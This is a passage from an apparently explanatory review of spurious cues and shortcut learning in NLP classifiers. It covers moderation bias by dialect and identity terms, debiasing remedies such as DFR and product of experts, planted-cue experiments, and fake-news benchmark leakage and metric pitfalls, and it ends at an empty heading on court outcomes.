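In the Focus part, answers of more than 300 words were more likely to be the rejected ones (odds ratio 6.4). In the mathematics part, answers with the phrase "let me help you solve this step by step" were more likely to be the preferred ones (odds ratio 22.7). In the safety part, a refusal phrase in reply to a request for personal information had an odds ratio of 161. Of the six parts, the one that tests precise instruction-following yielded nothing from 95 candidates.

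These results describe the dataset, and the sentiment experiment shows why they should not be read as evidence that models rely on these cues. Some of the cues may not be spurious, since the safety part presumably rewards refusing to hand over personal information. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites work that tested reward models directly for dialect, a cue with clearer stakes. On average, the models were 4% less accurate on texts in African American English, and they often scored the more mainstream version higher.

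| Task | Cues tested | Used by BERT | Used by RoBERTa | Average fall in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference (MultiNLI) | 10 | 9 | 6 | 7–15 points |
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 5 | 0 | not tested | 0.3 points |
| Sentiment (IMDB) | 8 | 0 | not tested | 0.7 points |
| Moderation (CivilComments) | 10 | 10 | 10 | 24–67 points |
| Preferences (RewardBench 2) | 0 | not tested | not tested | not measured |

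### A better model on one task, a worse one on the other

RoBERTa has the same basic design as BERT but was pretrained more extensively. It scored 74.5% on HANS, the test of word-overlap rules, compared with 52.4% for BERT. On CivilComments, RoBERTa did worse, with a worst-group accuracy of 55.7% compared with BERT's 59.0%. These are averages over three training runs, and the gap on CivilComments is larger than the variation between runs.

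Ravuru and Srivastava suggest that stronger pretraining helps a model rely less on word overlap but does nothing to separate identity from toxicity, and may even lead the model to learn demographic shortcuts more strongly. Their counterfactual edits don't support that last suggestion. For all six cues made of identity terms, the edits lowered the probability slightly less for RoBERTa than for BERT. RoBERTa's lower worst-group score must have some other source, perhaps how readily it calls a comment toxic. Still, choosing a moderation model by its HANS score would have meant choosing RoBERTa, which did worse on its worst group than BERT did.

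### Two remedies

Deep feature reweighting (DFR) assumes that a classifier with standard training has learned the real evidence but gives it too little weight. The method freezes every layer except the last, which turns the network's internal representation of a text into label scores, and refits that layer on equal numbers of texts from every group. Earlier versions needed people to mark the groups, but UNMASK forms them automatically by running the Python code for each confirmed cue over the training set.

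Product of experts keeps the main model from learning what the cues can already predict. A small model first learns to predict the label from the cues alone. During training, the method multiplies its probabilities by those of the main model:

p(y | x) ∝ p_main(y | x) × p_cue(y | cues in x)

Suppose the main model gives three labels equal probability. If the cue model gives the correct label a probability of 0.8, so does the product, which leaves little error for the main model to correct. If the cue model gives the correct label only 0.1, the error is large, and the main model must use other evidence in the text to reduce it. Developers discard the cue model after training.

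The table gives worst-group accuracy on both tasks. For inference, the groups combine the three labels with the presence or absence of negation.

| Training method | Inference, BERT | Inference, RoBERTa | Moderation, BERT | Moderation, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62.1% | 71.3% | 59.0% | 55.7% |
| DFR | 37.9% | 70.9% | 71.8% | 72.1% |
| Product of experts | 71.3% | 77.0% | 66.0% | 64.9% |
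| Product of experts, reweighted by group | 73.2% | 77.0% | 64.7% | 61.8% |

DFR did best of these methods on moderation and worst on inference, where it greatly reduced BERT's performance. The reweighted product of experts did best on HANS (65.0% for BERT and 78.6% for RoBERTa) but had the smallest gains on moderation. The inference columns are somewhat rough, since the hardest group has only 87 test pairs and is defined by negation, a cue the remedies also target. The HANS results, which avoid that overlap, also show that DFR doesn't help on inference.

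The proposed explanation is that refitting the last layer is enough for toxicity because the task has two labels, the cues all point to one of them, and BERT's representation already separates the two well. In inference, on this account, the cues are spread over three labels and the last layer isn't flexible enough to correct for them. This is plausible, but nobody has tested it by changing one of these properties at a time. It also doesn't explain why DFR hurt BERT so badly on inference but left RoBERTa almost unchanged.

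On moderation, DFR did as well with the automatic groups as with hand-labeled identities, which gave 70.1% in an earlier study. When Ravuru and Srivastava instead defined the groups by the ten single words most strongly associated with a label, all of them insults, DFR's average fell to 64.8%, with large differences between runs. The counterfactual test contributed less, since dropping the one cue that failed the stricter test raised BERT's score by 1.2 points, which is within the variation between runs.

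### What moderation errors do to speakers

In comment moderation, a false alarm can remove a harmless comment, and a miss can leave someone exposed to abuse. The same people may suffer both errors, because members of a group often both mention the group and are targeted by abuse about it.

The classic evidence on false alarms concerns dialect. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier on about 25,000 tweets that crowd workers had labeled as hateful, offensive or neither. Among tweets the workers had not considered offensive, the classifier labeled 46.3% of those in African American English as offensive, against 9.0% of those in white-aligned English. Yet its overall accuracy was higher on African American English (94.3% against 87.5%), because the workers had labeled so many of those tweets offensive that a classifier could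 score well by doing the same. An audit of accuracy by dialect would therefore have found that the classifier served speakers of African American English better.

The labels were part of the problem. In an experiment with 1,351 tweets, Sap and colleagues told some annotators which dialect a tweet was probably in and asked them to consider the author's likely race. The average offensiveness rating of tweets in African American English fell from 0.55 to 0.44, on a scale from 0 (not offensive to anyone) to 1. The cue had entered the data through annotators who misread a dialect, whereas cues entered SNLI through workers who wrote text to fit a label. Because the same kind of annotators labeled the test data, the 46.3% may understate the true rate of false alarms.

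Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, found the same pattern in classifiers trained on each of five Twitter datasets. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, found it in a newer, widely used BERT toxicity model, which on average scored African American English as 1.8 times more toxic than standard American English.

Commercial moderation services have also relied on identity terms. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent about five million queries to five of them in 2024 and found that they often used words such as "black" to predict hate speech. The services differed greatly in how often they flagged harmless comments and missed toxic ones, so a platform's choice of vendor determined which of these errors its users mostly faced. On a sample of Civil Comments that was half toxic, Google's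 service flagged 58% of the harmless comments and missed 2% of the toxic ones, while Perspective, from Google's sister company Jigsaw, flagged 3% and missed 21%.

### Language models as moderators

Platforms are now replacing such services with language models that follow a written policy. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, tested four recent models from Chinese developers on 421 template sentences from HateCheck, a public test suite. Each template appears in seven versions that differ only in the group they name. All four had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on hateful texts and on harmless texts) above 95% on the whole suite.

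On harmless sentences, most differences between groups disappeared once the wording was the same. Much of the apparent bias in false alarms came from reclaimed slurs, which the suite includes only for some groups. On hateful sentences, two of the models missed abuse of women more often than the same abuse of other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points. Hy4 Preview, which had the larger gap, classed "I really can't stand trans people like you" as hate speech but described the version about women as personal dislike of an individual. When Wang and Song added a definition of hate speech that explicitly lists sex, its gap shrank only to 6.7 points, a change within the margin of error.

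The identity term still affects the decision, but here it makes the model less likely to flag a sentence. Someone who carried over the older finding that naming a group triggers false alarms would test only harmless sentences and miss this effect. The UNMASK search would probably have missed it too, since its ten CivilComments cues included no terms for men or women.

Language models do much worse when a slur's meaning depends on who is speaking. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested eight systems, including GPT-4o and several purpose-built moderation models, on 300 posts from the corpus introduced in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026). Each post contained one of three slurs, and members of the affected communities had labeled it reclaimed or derogatory. The systems agreed with these labels little better than chance, and for the slur that Black communities have reclaimed, nearly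 all agreed less often than chance would predict. Most of the systems are now a few model generations old. One of the eight, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed post, but its developers built it to screen requests to chatbots, not free-standing posts.

### Fewer false alarms, more misses

Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, argue that systems produce both false alarms and misses because they judge harm by vocabulary. They warn that a remedy for one error can worsen the other. Two of the three work for a company that sells safety software. Their tests only partly support a shared cause. They tested five open systems in eleven languages, and only one system made both errors most often in the same language. The warning about remedies has better support.

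In product-of-experts runs on CivilComments, Ravuru and Srivastava compared a BERT classifier debiased with UNMASK's cues, most of which are identity terms, with classifiers debiased with three simpler cue lists. The UNMASK version was more accurate on harmless comments for all eight identities, by 0.1 to 6.1 points, with the largest gains on comments that mention Black or LGBTQ people. It was less accurate on toxic comments for all eight, by 0.9 to 5.9 points. Suppressing the link between identity and toxicity reduced false alarms on comments that mention a group, but it also made the classifier miss more abuse that mentions the same group.

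The comparison is between treated classifiers, so it doesn't show that the remedy caused more misses than standard training. On toxic comments that mention Christians, the UNMASK version got 67% right, compared with 59% for standard training. But the pattern is consistent across all 16 groups, which is hard to attribute to chance. It doesn't show up in summary scores, because the treated classifiers' averages over the groups were within 0.6 points of one another.

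Chance and Chang saw something similar when they added a statement that reclaimed language is not a violation to the written policy of ShieldGemma, a Google moderation model. The model's average violation score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses, as intended, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones. Its F1 score for recognising reclaimed use, which combines precision with the share of reclaimed posts the model identifies, rose from 0.45 to 0.64. But the model had mostly become more lenient and was no better at telling the two uses apart.

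Whether such a trade is worth making depends on how common abuse is and how the harm of a miss compares with that of a false alarm. Suppose that 1,000 comments mention a group, 100 of them are abusive, and a remedy lowers the false-alarm rate by five percentage points while raising the miss rate by five. The remedy spares 45 harmless comments and lets 5 more abusive ones through, so it is a net benefit if a miss does less than nine times the harm of a false alarm. In a forum under attack, where half of the comments are abusive, it spares 25 harmless comments and lets 25 more abusive ones through, so it does net harm if a miss is worse than a false alarm.

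## The same planted cue in different datasets

UNMASK ran the same search on every dataset, but the cues it found differed between them. The difference between a 67-point shift for insults and an 11-point shift for word overlap may therefore come from the cues, the datasets or both. Researchers can separate the two by planting a cue, which means adding a word, name or date to some of the training texts so that it correlates with one label. They then know how often the cue appears and how closely it tracks the label, and they can plant the same cue in other datasets.

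Planting a cue also makes it easy to confirm that a model uses it. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021), a model trained on data that included texts with a planted cue scored 100% on a synthetic test set. A similar model trained only on the original texts scored at chance, so the difference must come from the cue.

### How little planting it takes

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, planted actors' names in film reviews. One actor appeared only in positive training reviews and another only in negative ones, and together they appeared in 0.3% of the 24,862 reviews. GPT-2, an early language model, then classified test reviews in which one of these names replaced the original actor's name. The name from the negative training reviews lowered accuracy on positive test reviews from 84% to 54%, and the name from the positive training reviews lowered accuracy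 on negative test reviews from 70% to 33%.

When the names appeared in 1% of the training reviews, the model misclassified every test review whose name contradicted its label. When each name appeared in only 0.1% of the training reviews, and a fifth of those reviews had the opposite label, accuracy on test reviews with contradicting names still fell by 4 points.

A cue in 0.3% of texts would appear about 15 times in one of UNMASK's 5,000-text samples, so a search like this could easily miss it. But Eshuijs and colleagues cut each review to two sentences around a name, so the effect may be smaller in full reviews.

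### One kind of token, four datasets

Mateos Salles, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA Users Beware*, planted the same kinds of token in four datasets. (A token is a word or a piece of a word, the unit in which a language model reads text.) They define a spurious token by its conditional entropy, which measures how uncertain the label remains once one knows that the text contains token t:

H(y | t) = − Σ_y p(y | t) log₂ p(y | t)

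With two labels, a token that appears equally often with both has an entropy of 1 bit. The entropy falls to 0.47 bits if 90% of its appearances are with one label, and to 0 if all of them are. A token counts as spurious if its entropy is far lower than that of other tokens. Entropy doesn't measure relevance to the task, so an opinion word that predicts one label strongly enough would also qualify. The planted tokens were dates, country names and HTML tags, which are irrelevant to all four tasks.

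The models had between 22 million and 8 billion parameters, and most of the experiments fine-tuned them (trained them further for a particular task) by low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. This method freezes a model's weights and trains a small correction to them. For a weight matrix W with d rows and d columns, the new matrix is

W′ = W + BA

where B has only r columns and A only r rows. The number r is the rank, which limits how complex the correction can be. If d is 1,000, a correction of rank 1 has 2,000 trainable numbers and one of rank 64 has 128,000, compared with a million in W itself.

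In what might be called heavy planting, half of the texts with one particular label received tokens amounting to 10% of their length. The score is

gap = balanced accuracy with the cue − balanced accuracy without it

where the test set with the cue has the same planting as the training data.

The reliance finding holds in almost every case. Mateos Salles and colleagues report 84 gaps for heavy planting with LoRA, and 82 are above zero. A single token per text can be enough to cause this reliance. A model trained on film reviews in which every review with one label contained a date assigned that label to 98–99% of 25,000 test reviews when all of them contained a date.

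The size finding is another matter. These are the gaps for the smallest model, in percentage points:

| Dataset | Labels | Gap at rank 1 | Gap at rank 64 | Largest possible gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 2 | 20.14 | 6.97 | 25.0 |
| Financial text | 3 | 0 | 5.89 | 16.7 |
| Commonsense questions | 5 | 9.49 | 9.96 | 10.0 |
| Professional biographies | 28 | 0 | 0.85 | 1.8 |

Raising the rank from 1 to 64 cut the gap on film reviews by two-thirds, left it near 10 on commonsense questions and increased it on the other two datasets. The gap on film reviews fell for all six models, but the gap on biographies rose for three of the four models tested. Someone who had tested only film reviews might therefore have recommended a high rank to reduce the gap.

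The last column follows from the design. Unmarked texts are identical in both test sets, so the gap can come only from the marked half of one label's texts. Balanced accuracy gives each of the K labels equal weight, which limits the gap to 50/K points. The gap of 0.85 points on biographies is therefore 48% of its maximum, while the gap of 6.97 on film reviews is 28%. A reader who compared only the raw gaps would wrongly conclude that sorting biographies by occupation, the closest of the four tasks to hiring, is the safest.

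On commonsense questions, the smallest model's gap was close to the maximum at every rank. It must have answered nearly all the marked questions correctly with the token and nearly all incorrectly without it. It had learned to give the answer paired with the token when the token was present and almost never otherwise.

Dividing by the maximum doesn't fully solve the problem, because the token cannot improve an answer that is already right. Llama 3 8B had a gap of only 0.95 points on film reviews at rank 1. It may have mostly ignored the token, or it may have followed the token every time but gained little because it would have judged 96% of the marked reviews correctly without it. Distinguishing these cases requires putting the token on texts whose label contradicts it, as Eshuijs and colleagues did with their actors.

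Several other results vary with the details of the experiment:

- With a single country name per marked film review, a higher rank increased the gap of a 335-million-parameter model from 0.67 to 3.00 points. With a single date, it reduced the gap slightly, from 4.21 to 3.62.
- Longer training reduced the smallest model's rank-1 gap on film reviews from 20.14 points after 500 steps to 5.27 after 30,000. At rank 64 the gap was then 4.34, so most of the advantage of a high rank had disappeared. Mateos Salles and colleagues conclude that longer training does not help, but their figures only show that it does not remove the gap.
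- Mistral Small, with 24 billion parameters, had a gap of 12.3 points on film reviews, far above that of the smaller Llama 3 8B.
- Ordinary fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, left gaps of 1.5 to 14.8 points on film reviews. The weakness is therefore not peculiar to LoRA, whatever the paper's title suggests.

### Why the size changes when the cue does not

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity, which is how well it predicts the label, from its availability, which is how easily a model can extract and use it. Networks sometimes prefer a more available feature to a more predictive one. Planting the same cue in different datasets can keep both properties of the cue roughly constant, but the real evidence still differs. Opinion words in a film review are easy to find and use, whereas a commonsense question requires knowledge that a small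 model may not have, so the cue has less competition from the real evidence in the commonsense task.

The commonsense results fit this account. The three smallest models had gaps of 9.0 to 10.0 points at every rank, but Llama 3 8B, which could probably answer more of the questions without the cue, had gaps of 3.0 to 3.5 points. This is weak evidence at best, because the models also differ in other ways.

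*Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) found a similar result on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. The paper used COCONUT, which trains a model to reason in internal vectors instead of words, on data in which option C was correct 75% of the time. Accuracy on the validation questions fell only slightly, but the share of the model's wrong answers that were C rose from about 30% to about 70%. The shortcut was hard to see in the overall score because it mattered most when the model did not know the answer.

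### One word in restaurant reviews and emotional comments

Dates scattered through a review are fairly easy to notice. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, had earlier planted subtler cues, including the word "honestly", in Yelp reviews with one to five stars and in Go Emotions, a set of comments labeled neutral, amusement, joy or excitement. In both datasets, "honestly" never appeared with the lowest label and always with the highest, and its frequency rose in equal steps in between. A second test set reversed this pattern.

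When the pattern was reversed, BERT's accuracy fell by 27 points on Yelp (from 63% to 36%) and by 71 points on Go Emotions (from 91% to 20%). Part of this difference comes from the choice of metric. On macro F1, which weights rare and common labels equally, BERT lost 31 points on Yelp and 48 on Go Emotions. The same word in the same model still had a larger effect on Go Emotions, but the loss there was about 1.6 times the loss on Yelp, rather than 2.6 times.

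The models' robustness ranking didn't carry over either. On Yelp, Llama 2 7B lost 4 points of macro F1 and Llama 3 8B lost 10, but on Go Emotions, Llama 2 7B lost 32 and Llama 3 8B lost 23. A developer who chose between them based on the Yelp results would have picked the less robust model for Go Emotions.

The results for remedies were more consistent. Zhou and colleagues tested three methods on five kinds of cue in both datasets. Two of the methods, A2R and CR, are designed to select the part of a text that justifies the label. The third, AFR, retrains the last layer with extra weight on underrepresented groups, much as DFR does.

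| Planted cue | Smallest loss on Yelp | Smallest loss on Go Emotions |
|---|---|---|
| "Honestly" | A2R | A2R |
| Synonyms of "honestly" | A2R | CR and A2R, almost equal |
| A sentence naming a country or a city | A2R | A2R |
| Formal or casual style | CR | CR |
| Shakespeare's or Hemingway's style | CR | CR |

The best method depended much more on the kind of cue than on the dataset. A2R selects whole sentences, so it lost about one point or less when the cue was a sentence it could leave out, such as "I wrote this review in Tokyo". Selecting sentences doesn't remove a style that runs through the whole text, and on Yelp A2R did worse than untreated BERT with both style cues. This is encouraging for anyone who knows what kind of cue their data contain. But A2R and CR also scored well below BERT on the test sets with the original pattern, and the two datasets are fairly similar, since both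 tasks involve predicting a degree of feeling.

### Sentence structure tied to a subject area

A cue can be a grammatical pattern rather than a word. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, planted an association between grammar and subject matter. They took pairs of related names, such as Paris and France, from Wikipedia-based data and gave each type of relation its own sequence of parts of speech. Statements about countries, for example, took the form "X is generally understood to have a fundamental association with Y". They then fine-tuned three sizes of OLMo 2, an open language model, to supply the second name.

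The instruction-tuned models were right 92–94% of the time with the usual structure for the relation, but 40–51% of the time with a structure borrowed from another subject area. The loss was about as large for the model with 13 billion parameters (54 points) as for the one with 1 billion (51 points). When Shaib and colleagues kept the structure but replaced key words with their opposites, accuracy stayed at 90–93%. Random words in the same grammatical slots reduced it to 13–24%, so the models had not ignored the words altogether.

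The drop across subject areas is hard to interpret because the researchers deliberately kept the wording neutral. A prompt says only that X has some relationship with something, so the structure was the main clue to which fact was expected, and a person who knew all the facts might not have known which one to give. The test with opposites is better evidence that structure can override meaning. None of the models tested were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

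### When the cue is also evidence

A planted date is independent of everything in the review that bears on its verdict. The ideal model ignores it, and any method that makes a model do so is an improvement. Cues in medicine and hiring, such as a patient's age, are often harder to separate from relevant information. For example, a gap in a résumé may indicate a past illness as well as a lack of recent experience.

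The contrast Joshi and colleagues found between irrelevant and necessary cues is partly a contrast between planted and natural ones. They put "!!" in a quarter of MultiNLI's sentence pairs, 90% of them labeled neutral, and compared this cue with word overlap, which occurs naturally and is part of the evidence for the label. Balancing and erasure worked as intended for "!!" but not for overlap. For example, RoBERTa trained only on high-overlap pairs, balanced so that overlap could not predict the label, still did badly on low-overlap pairs, especially entailments, which call for different knowledge. The remedies' success with a planted cue thus did not carry over to a natural one, even with the same task and model.

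One response is to remove the correlation without removing the feature. In *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) fine-tune a model once with LoRA and treat the strongest direction in the resulting correction as the spurious factor. They then restart from the original model and subtract the part of each training update that lies along this direction. The model keeps what it had already learned about the factor but learns no new dependence on it. In one test, fine-tuning on financial advice from right-leaning Reddit posts had shifted a model's answers on unrelated political topics to the right. The method cut this shift by more than half and improved the financial advice.

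However, the mathematical guarantee assumes that the factor and the task were unrelated in the model's original training data and became associated only in the new data. This is plausible for political slant and retirement savings, but age and disease are related in almost any large collection of medical text, so the guarantee doesn't apply to them. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues regard this as correct behaviour, because a natural association is not spurious. But a hospital's records can exaggerate a real association between age and a disease, and a model trained on them would then need to use age less without ignoring it.

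## Fake-news detection

Planted cues are easy to recognise as spurious because researchers put them there. In fake-news detection, a natural cue often arises because researchers take the real articles from one set of publishers and the fake ones from another. A model can then predict the label by recognising a publisher's style, so a high score on such data doesn't show that it can tell true stories from false ones. A platform that acts on a wrong label may suppress honest journalism or let a false story spread.

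### The ISOT corpus

ISOT, a widely used corpus, combines 21,417 articles from the news agency Reuters with 23,481 from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. Published classifiers routinely score above 98% on it. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, investigated what these scores mean. The main measure is

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where the precision P is the share of flagged articles that are fake, and the recall R is the share of fake articles that the model flags.

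Every article in ISOT has a subject field, which is always "politicsNews" or "worldnews" for real articles and one of six other values, such as "left-news", for fake ones. A classifier given only this field scored an F1 of 1.000. This is an extreme counterpart of the hypothesis-only baselines in natural language inference.

The articles themselves contain two other giveaways. The name "Reuters" appears in 99.2% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones, and 19.4% of the test articles in an ordinary random split are exact copies of training articles. Without the subject field, a simple linear model (logistic regression on words and word pairs) scored 0.9935 with both of these present and 0.9814 with them removed, so it is nearly perfect without any of the three giveaways. Verma calls all three leakage, but the agency's name would also be available when judging a new article, so it is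 better described as a cue.

The remaining cues are mostly house style. The word "said" and the names of weekdays, which are typical of agency reports, are among the strongest signs of a real article. Signs of a fake one include "video", "featured" and "getty", which come from web pages and photo credits. After Verma deleted the 1,000 most heavily weighted words, the model still scored 0.926. With all words kept but only 543 training articles, it scored 0.933. As with the planted writing styles, deleting a single part of the text would not remove the cues.

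A publisher's record is reasonable to consider, and would be the main evidence for rating publishers, but it is a poor substitute for checking an individual article. *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets* (Zhou, Elfardy et al., 2021) gives the example of an accurate Daily Mail report that the politician Roy Moore was suing the comedian Sacha Baron Cohen. The paper's dataset labels the report unreliable because of the newspaper's overall rating. ISOT has a further problem, which is that no publisher in it has both true and false articles. A rule based on truth and a rule based on style would therefore fit the training data equally well, and standard training favours the one that is easier to learn.

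### Two ways to score a ranking

Classifiers like these score each article and flag those above a threshold. F1 depends on the threshold, so the audit also uses two measures that depend only on how the scores rank the articles.

ROC-AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen fake article scores higher than a randomly chosen real one. It is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for a perfect ranking. Average precision is the mean of the precision at each fake article in the ranking, where precision is the share of articles from the top down to that point that are fake.

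Suppose a model ranks four articles in the order fake, real, fake, real. Three of the four fake–real pairs are in the right order, so ROC-AUC is 0.75. Average precision is (1/1 + 2/3) / 2 = 0.83. If real articles become twice as common and the model scores them as before, the order becomes fake, real, real, fake, real, real. ROC-AUC is still 0.75, with six of eight pairs in the right order, but average precision falls to (1/1 + 2/4) / 2 = 0.75. *Metrics reloaded* (2022) points out that a random classifier's average precision equals the share of positives in the dataset.

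### New topics and a new class ratio

To test for a shift in topic, Verma trained models on articles with some subject labels and tested them on articles with the others. The real test articles were all world news. The audit compared DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, with a slightly stronger linear model than before. Fake articles made up 46.1% of the random test split but only 11.9% of the new-topic test set.

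| | Linear, random split | Linear, new topics | DistilBERT, random split | DistilBERT, new topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.9905 | 0.8067 | 0.9993 | 0.2592 |
| F1 with the class ratio restored | 0.9905 | 0.9427 | 0.9993 | 0.6886 |
| Average precision | 0.9995 | 0.9475 | 1.0000 | 0.8711 |
| ROC-AUC | 0.9995 | 0.9872 | 1.0000 | 0.9654 |

The linear model's F1 fell by 18.4 points, but most of this drop comes from the class ratio. On the new topics the model caught 95% of the fake articles, and its precision implies that it flagged about 5.5% of the real ones. The same two rates give very different results at the two ratios:

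| Per 1,000 articles | Fake articles caught | Real articles flagged | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 461 fake, 539 real | 438 | 29 | 94% | 0.94 |
| 119 fake, 881 real | 113 | 48 | 70% | 0.81 |

Verma confirmed this by randomly discarding real test articles to restore the original ratio, which raised F1 to 0.9427. The changed ratio therefore accounts for about 13.6 of the 18.4 points, and higher error rates account for the other 4.8. On the random split, the model had flagged only 0.6% of real articles.

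Average precision fell by 5.2 points for the linear model and 12.9 for DistilBERT. Verma attributes these falls entirely to a loss of discrimination (the ability to rank fake articles above real ones), on the grounds that average precision doesn't depend on the class ratio, but the four-article example shows that it does. ROC-AUC, which doesn't depend on the class ratio, fell by only 1.2 and 3.5 points.

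The loss of discrimination is real, however. When the audit split the corpus by date instead, fake articles made up 11.3% of the test set, about the same share as in the topic test, yet the linear model's average precision was 0.9964. A low share of fakes therefore reduces average precision very little when the ranking is nearly perfect, but more when the ranking is worse.

Comparing two models on the same test set avoids the ratio problem. DistilBERT did better than the linear model on the random split but had lower average precision on the new topics in all five training runs. The ranking of BERT and RoBERTa also reversed between inference and comment moderation.

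DistilBERT also had a badly placed threshold. Its precision and recall imply that it flagged about 77% of the real articles on new topics as fake, even though it ranked 97% of fake–real pairs correctly. The best possible threshold would have raised its F1 from 0.26 to 0.80, but finding that threshold requires labeled articles on the new topics. The problem did not show up in the validation data, which developers use to choose between versions of a model. Those data came from the training topics, and DistilBERT's F1 on them was 0.9995.

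Someone looking only at F1 could have blamed shortcut learning for all of these losses. The same mistake is possible wherever positives are rarer in deployment than in the benchmark. Before blaming a cue, researchers need to compare results at the same class ratio and check whether the decision threshold still suits the new data. If the model still separates the classes less well, the cause could be reliance on a cue or unfamiliar subject matter.

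The topic test is also fairly mild. The real articles in both the training and test data came from Reuters, so Reuters' style still predicted the label. The split by date has the same limitation.

### Testing on LIAR

Verma also tested the models on LIAR, a separately built set of short political statements that the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had rated for truth. The three models tested had ROC-AUCs between 0.54 and 0.57, and all were less accurate than calling every statement real (56%). A difference in class ratio cannot explain this result, since 43.6% of the LIAR statements counted as fake, close to ISOT's 46.1%.

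LIAR differs from ISOT in more than its cues. Its statements average 18 words, compared with about 415 for ISOT's articles, and they have no photo credits or house style. Verma acknowledges that the test changes the source and the type of text at once. The audit also did not train a model on LIAR, so it is unclear how well any model could do from the statements alone. The result is good evidence that training on ISOT teaches a model almost nothing about the truth of short claims, but it doesn't show how the same model would do on articles from other publishers.

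Other researchers have trained models on articles from many publishers and tested them on publishers not in the training data. Bozarth and Budak (2020), in *Toward a Better Performance Evaluation Framework for Fake News Classification*, did this for five existing classifiers, and Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues did it for RoBERTa. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2024), in *Yesterday's News*, used a much larger collection of 4.2 million articles from 488 publishers. They measured performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for random predictions and 1 for perfect ones.

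| Study | Measure | Known publishers | New publishers | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bozarth and Budak, one classifier | AUC | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.5 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Accuracy | 96.9% | 80.4% | 50% |
| Verhoeven and colleagues | Matthews coefficient | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0 |

Performance fell clearly in all three studies but stayed above chance. The class ratio is unlikely to explain the loss, because it was about the same for known and new publishers in the last two studies, and AUC does not depend on it. The near-chance result on LIAR therefore probably overstates the effect of changing publishers alone. A model trained on ISOT might still lose more performance than these models did, because all of ISOT's real articles come from a single agency.

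Haroon (2026), in *When Benchmarks Mislead*, tested transfer between ISOT and the WELFake article collection and reports 50% accuracy in both directions. This is weak evidence, because the paper also reports a macro F1 of 0.006 for the test on ISOT, which is impossible at that accuracy with equal classes. Even a model that gave every article the same label would score 0.33. WELFake also includes Reuters articles, so a complete failure would be surprising. The model did give nearly every ISOT article the same label, but a model can do this and still rank articles well, as DistilBERT's false alarms show.

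All five of Bozarth and Budak's classifiers also wrongly flagged credible right-leaning sites more often than credible left-leaning ones. The classifier with the highest F1 on new publishers (0.42) had a gap of 40 percentage points, while another with an F1 of 0.39 had a gap of only 10 points. If a false alarm can cost a credible site its advertising income, the second classifier may well be the better choice.

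### Same writer, true or false

The labels in all three studies describe publishers, so even the performance that carried over to new publishers may reflect a style that unreliable outlets share. Separating style from truth requires true and false texts from the same writer.

In *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) used a language model, Grover, to add short answers to CNN articles, then labeled each answer true or false. A detector trained on these examples was 71% accurate, compared with 51% for always choosing the more common label. Part of that accuracy came from answer length, because false answers tended to be longer. On short answers, the detector was 62% accurate. When the researchers instead changed two negations in New York Times articles, the detector was only 53% accurate at telling altered articles from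 originals.

The detector was much better at recognising whether a human or a machine had written a text than at judging whether the text was true, since style was poor evidence of truth. It distinguished Grover's answers from human-written ones with 83% accuracy, and entire machine-written articles from human-written ones with 94%.

Schuster and colleagues also gave the true-or-false task to two volunteers. The one who saw only the text scored an F1 of 0.68, and the one who could consult outside sources scored 0.84. With one person in each condition and about 100 examples, this result is only suggestive, but it is plausible because whether a claim is true usually depends on facts outside the text.

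### Detectors that consult evidence

Many newer systems search for evidence before judging a claim. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models on four datasets. Accuracy was 14 to 22 points higher with evidence chosen by human annotators than with evidence the systems had retrieved.

Access to evidence didn't always help. On ClimateCheck, a set of climate claims from social media, the most accurate model saw only the claims and reached 62% accuracy. It beat language models that were given retrieved evidence and the two best systems from a 2025 fact-checking competition. Usmanova and colleagues infer that the wording of the claims correlates with the labels. Poor retrieval also contributed, since the retrieved evidence made the language models less accurate. The system that did best on biomedical claims, with a macro F1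 of 0.70, scored only 0.31 on ClimateCheck.

Benchmarks that test whether a language model's answers are true can contain similar cues. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) trained a simple classifier on six surface features of the text, including its length. The classifier reached an AUC of 0.973 on HaluEval QA, a test for made-up answers, compared with 0.641 on MultiNLI. By this measure, the cues were much stronger in HaluEval QA, which has the more consequential label.

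A fact-checking system can reach the wrong verdict even when it has all the relevant evidence. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) traced evidence through one such system, using claims whose evidence was easy to find. A single search retrieved all the relevant evidence for 226 of 228 claims, yet 56 of the system's 62 errors on claims with evidence occurred when it had the complete evidence, so better retrieval could prevent few errors on such claims. Retrieval is a much larger part of the problem on ClimateCheck, where even the best system found only about a quarter of the relevant documents in its top 20 results.

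## Predicting court outcomes

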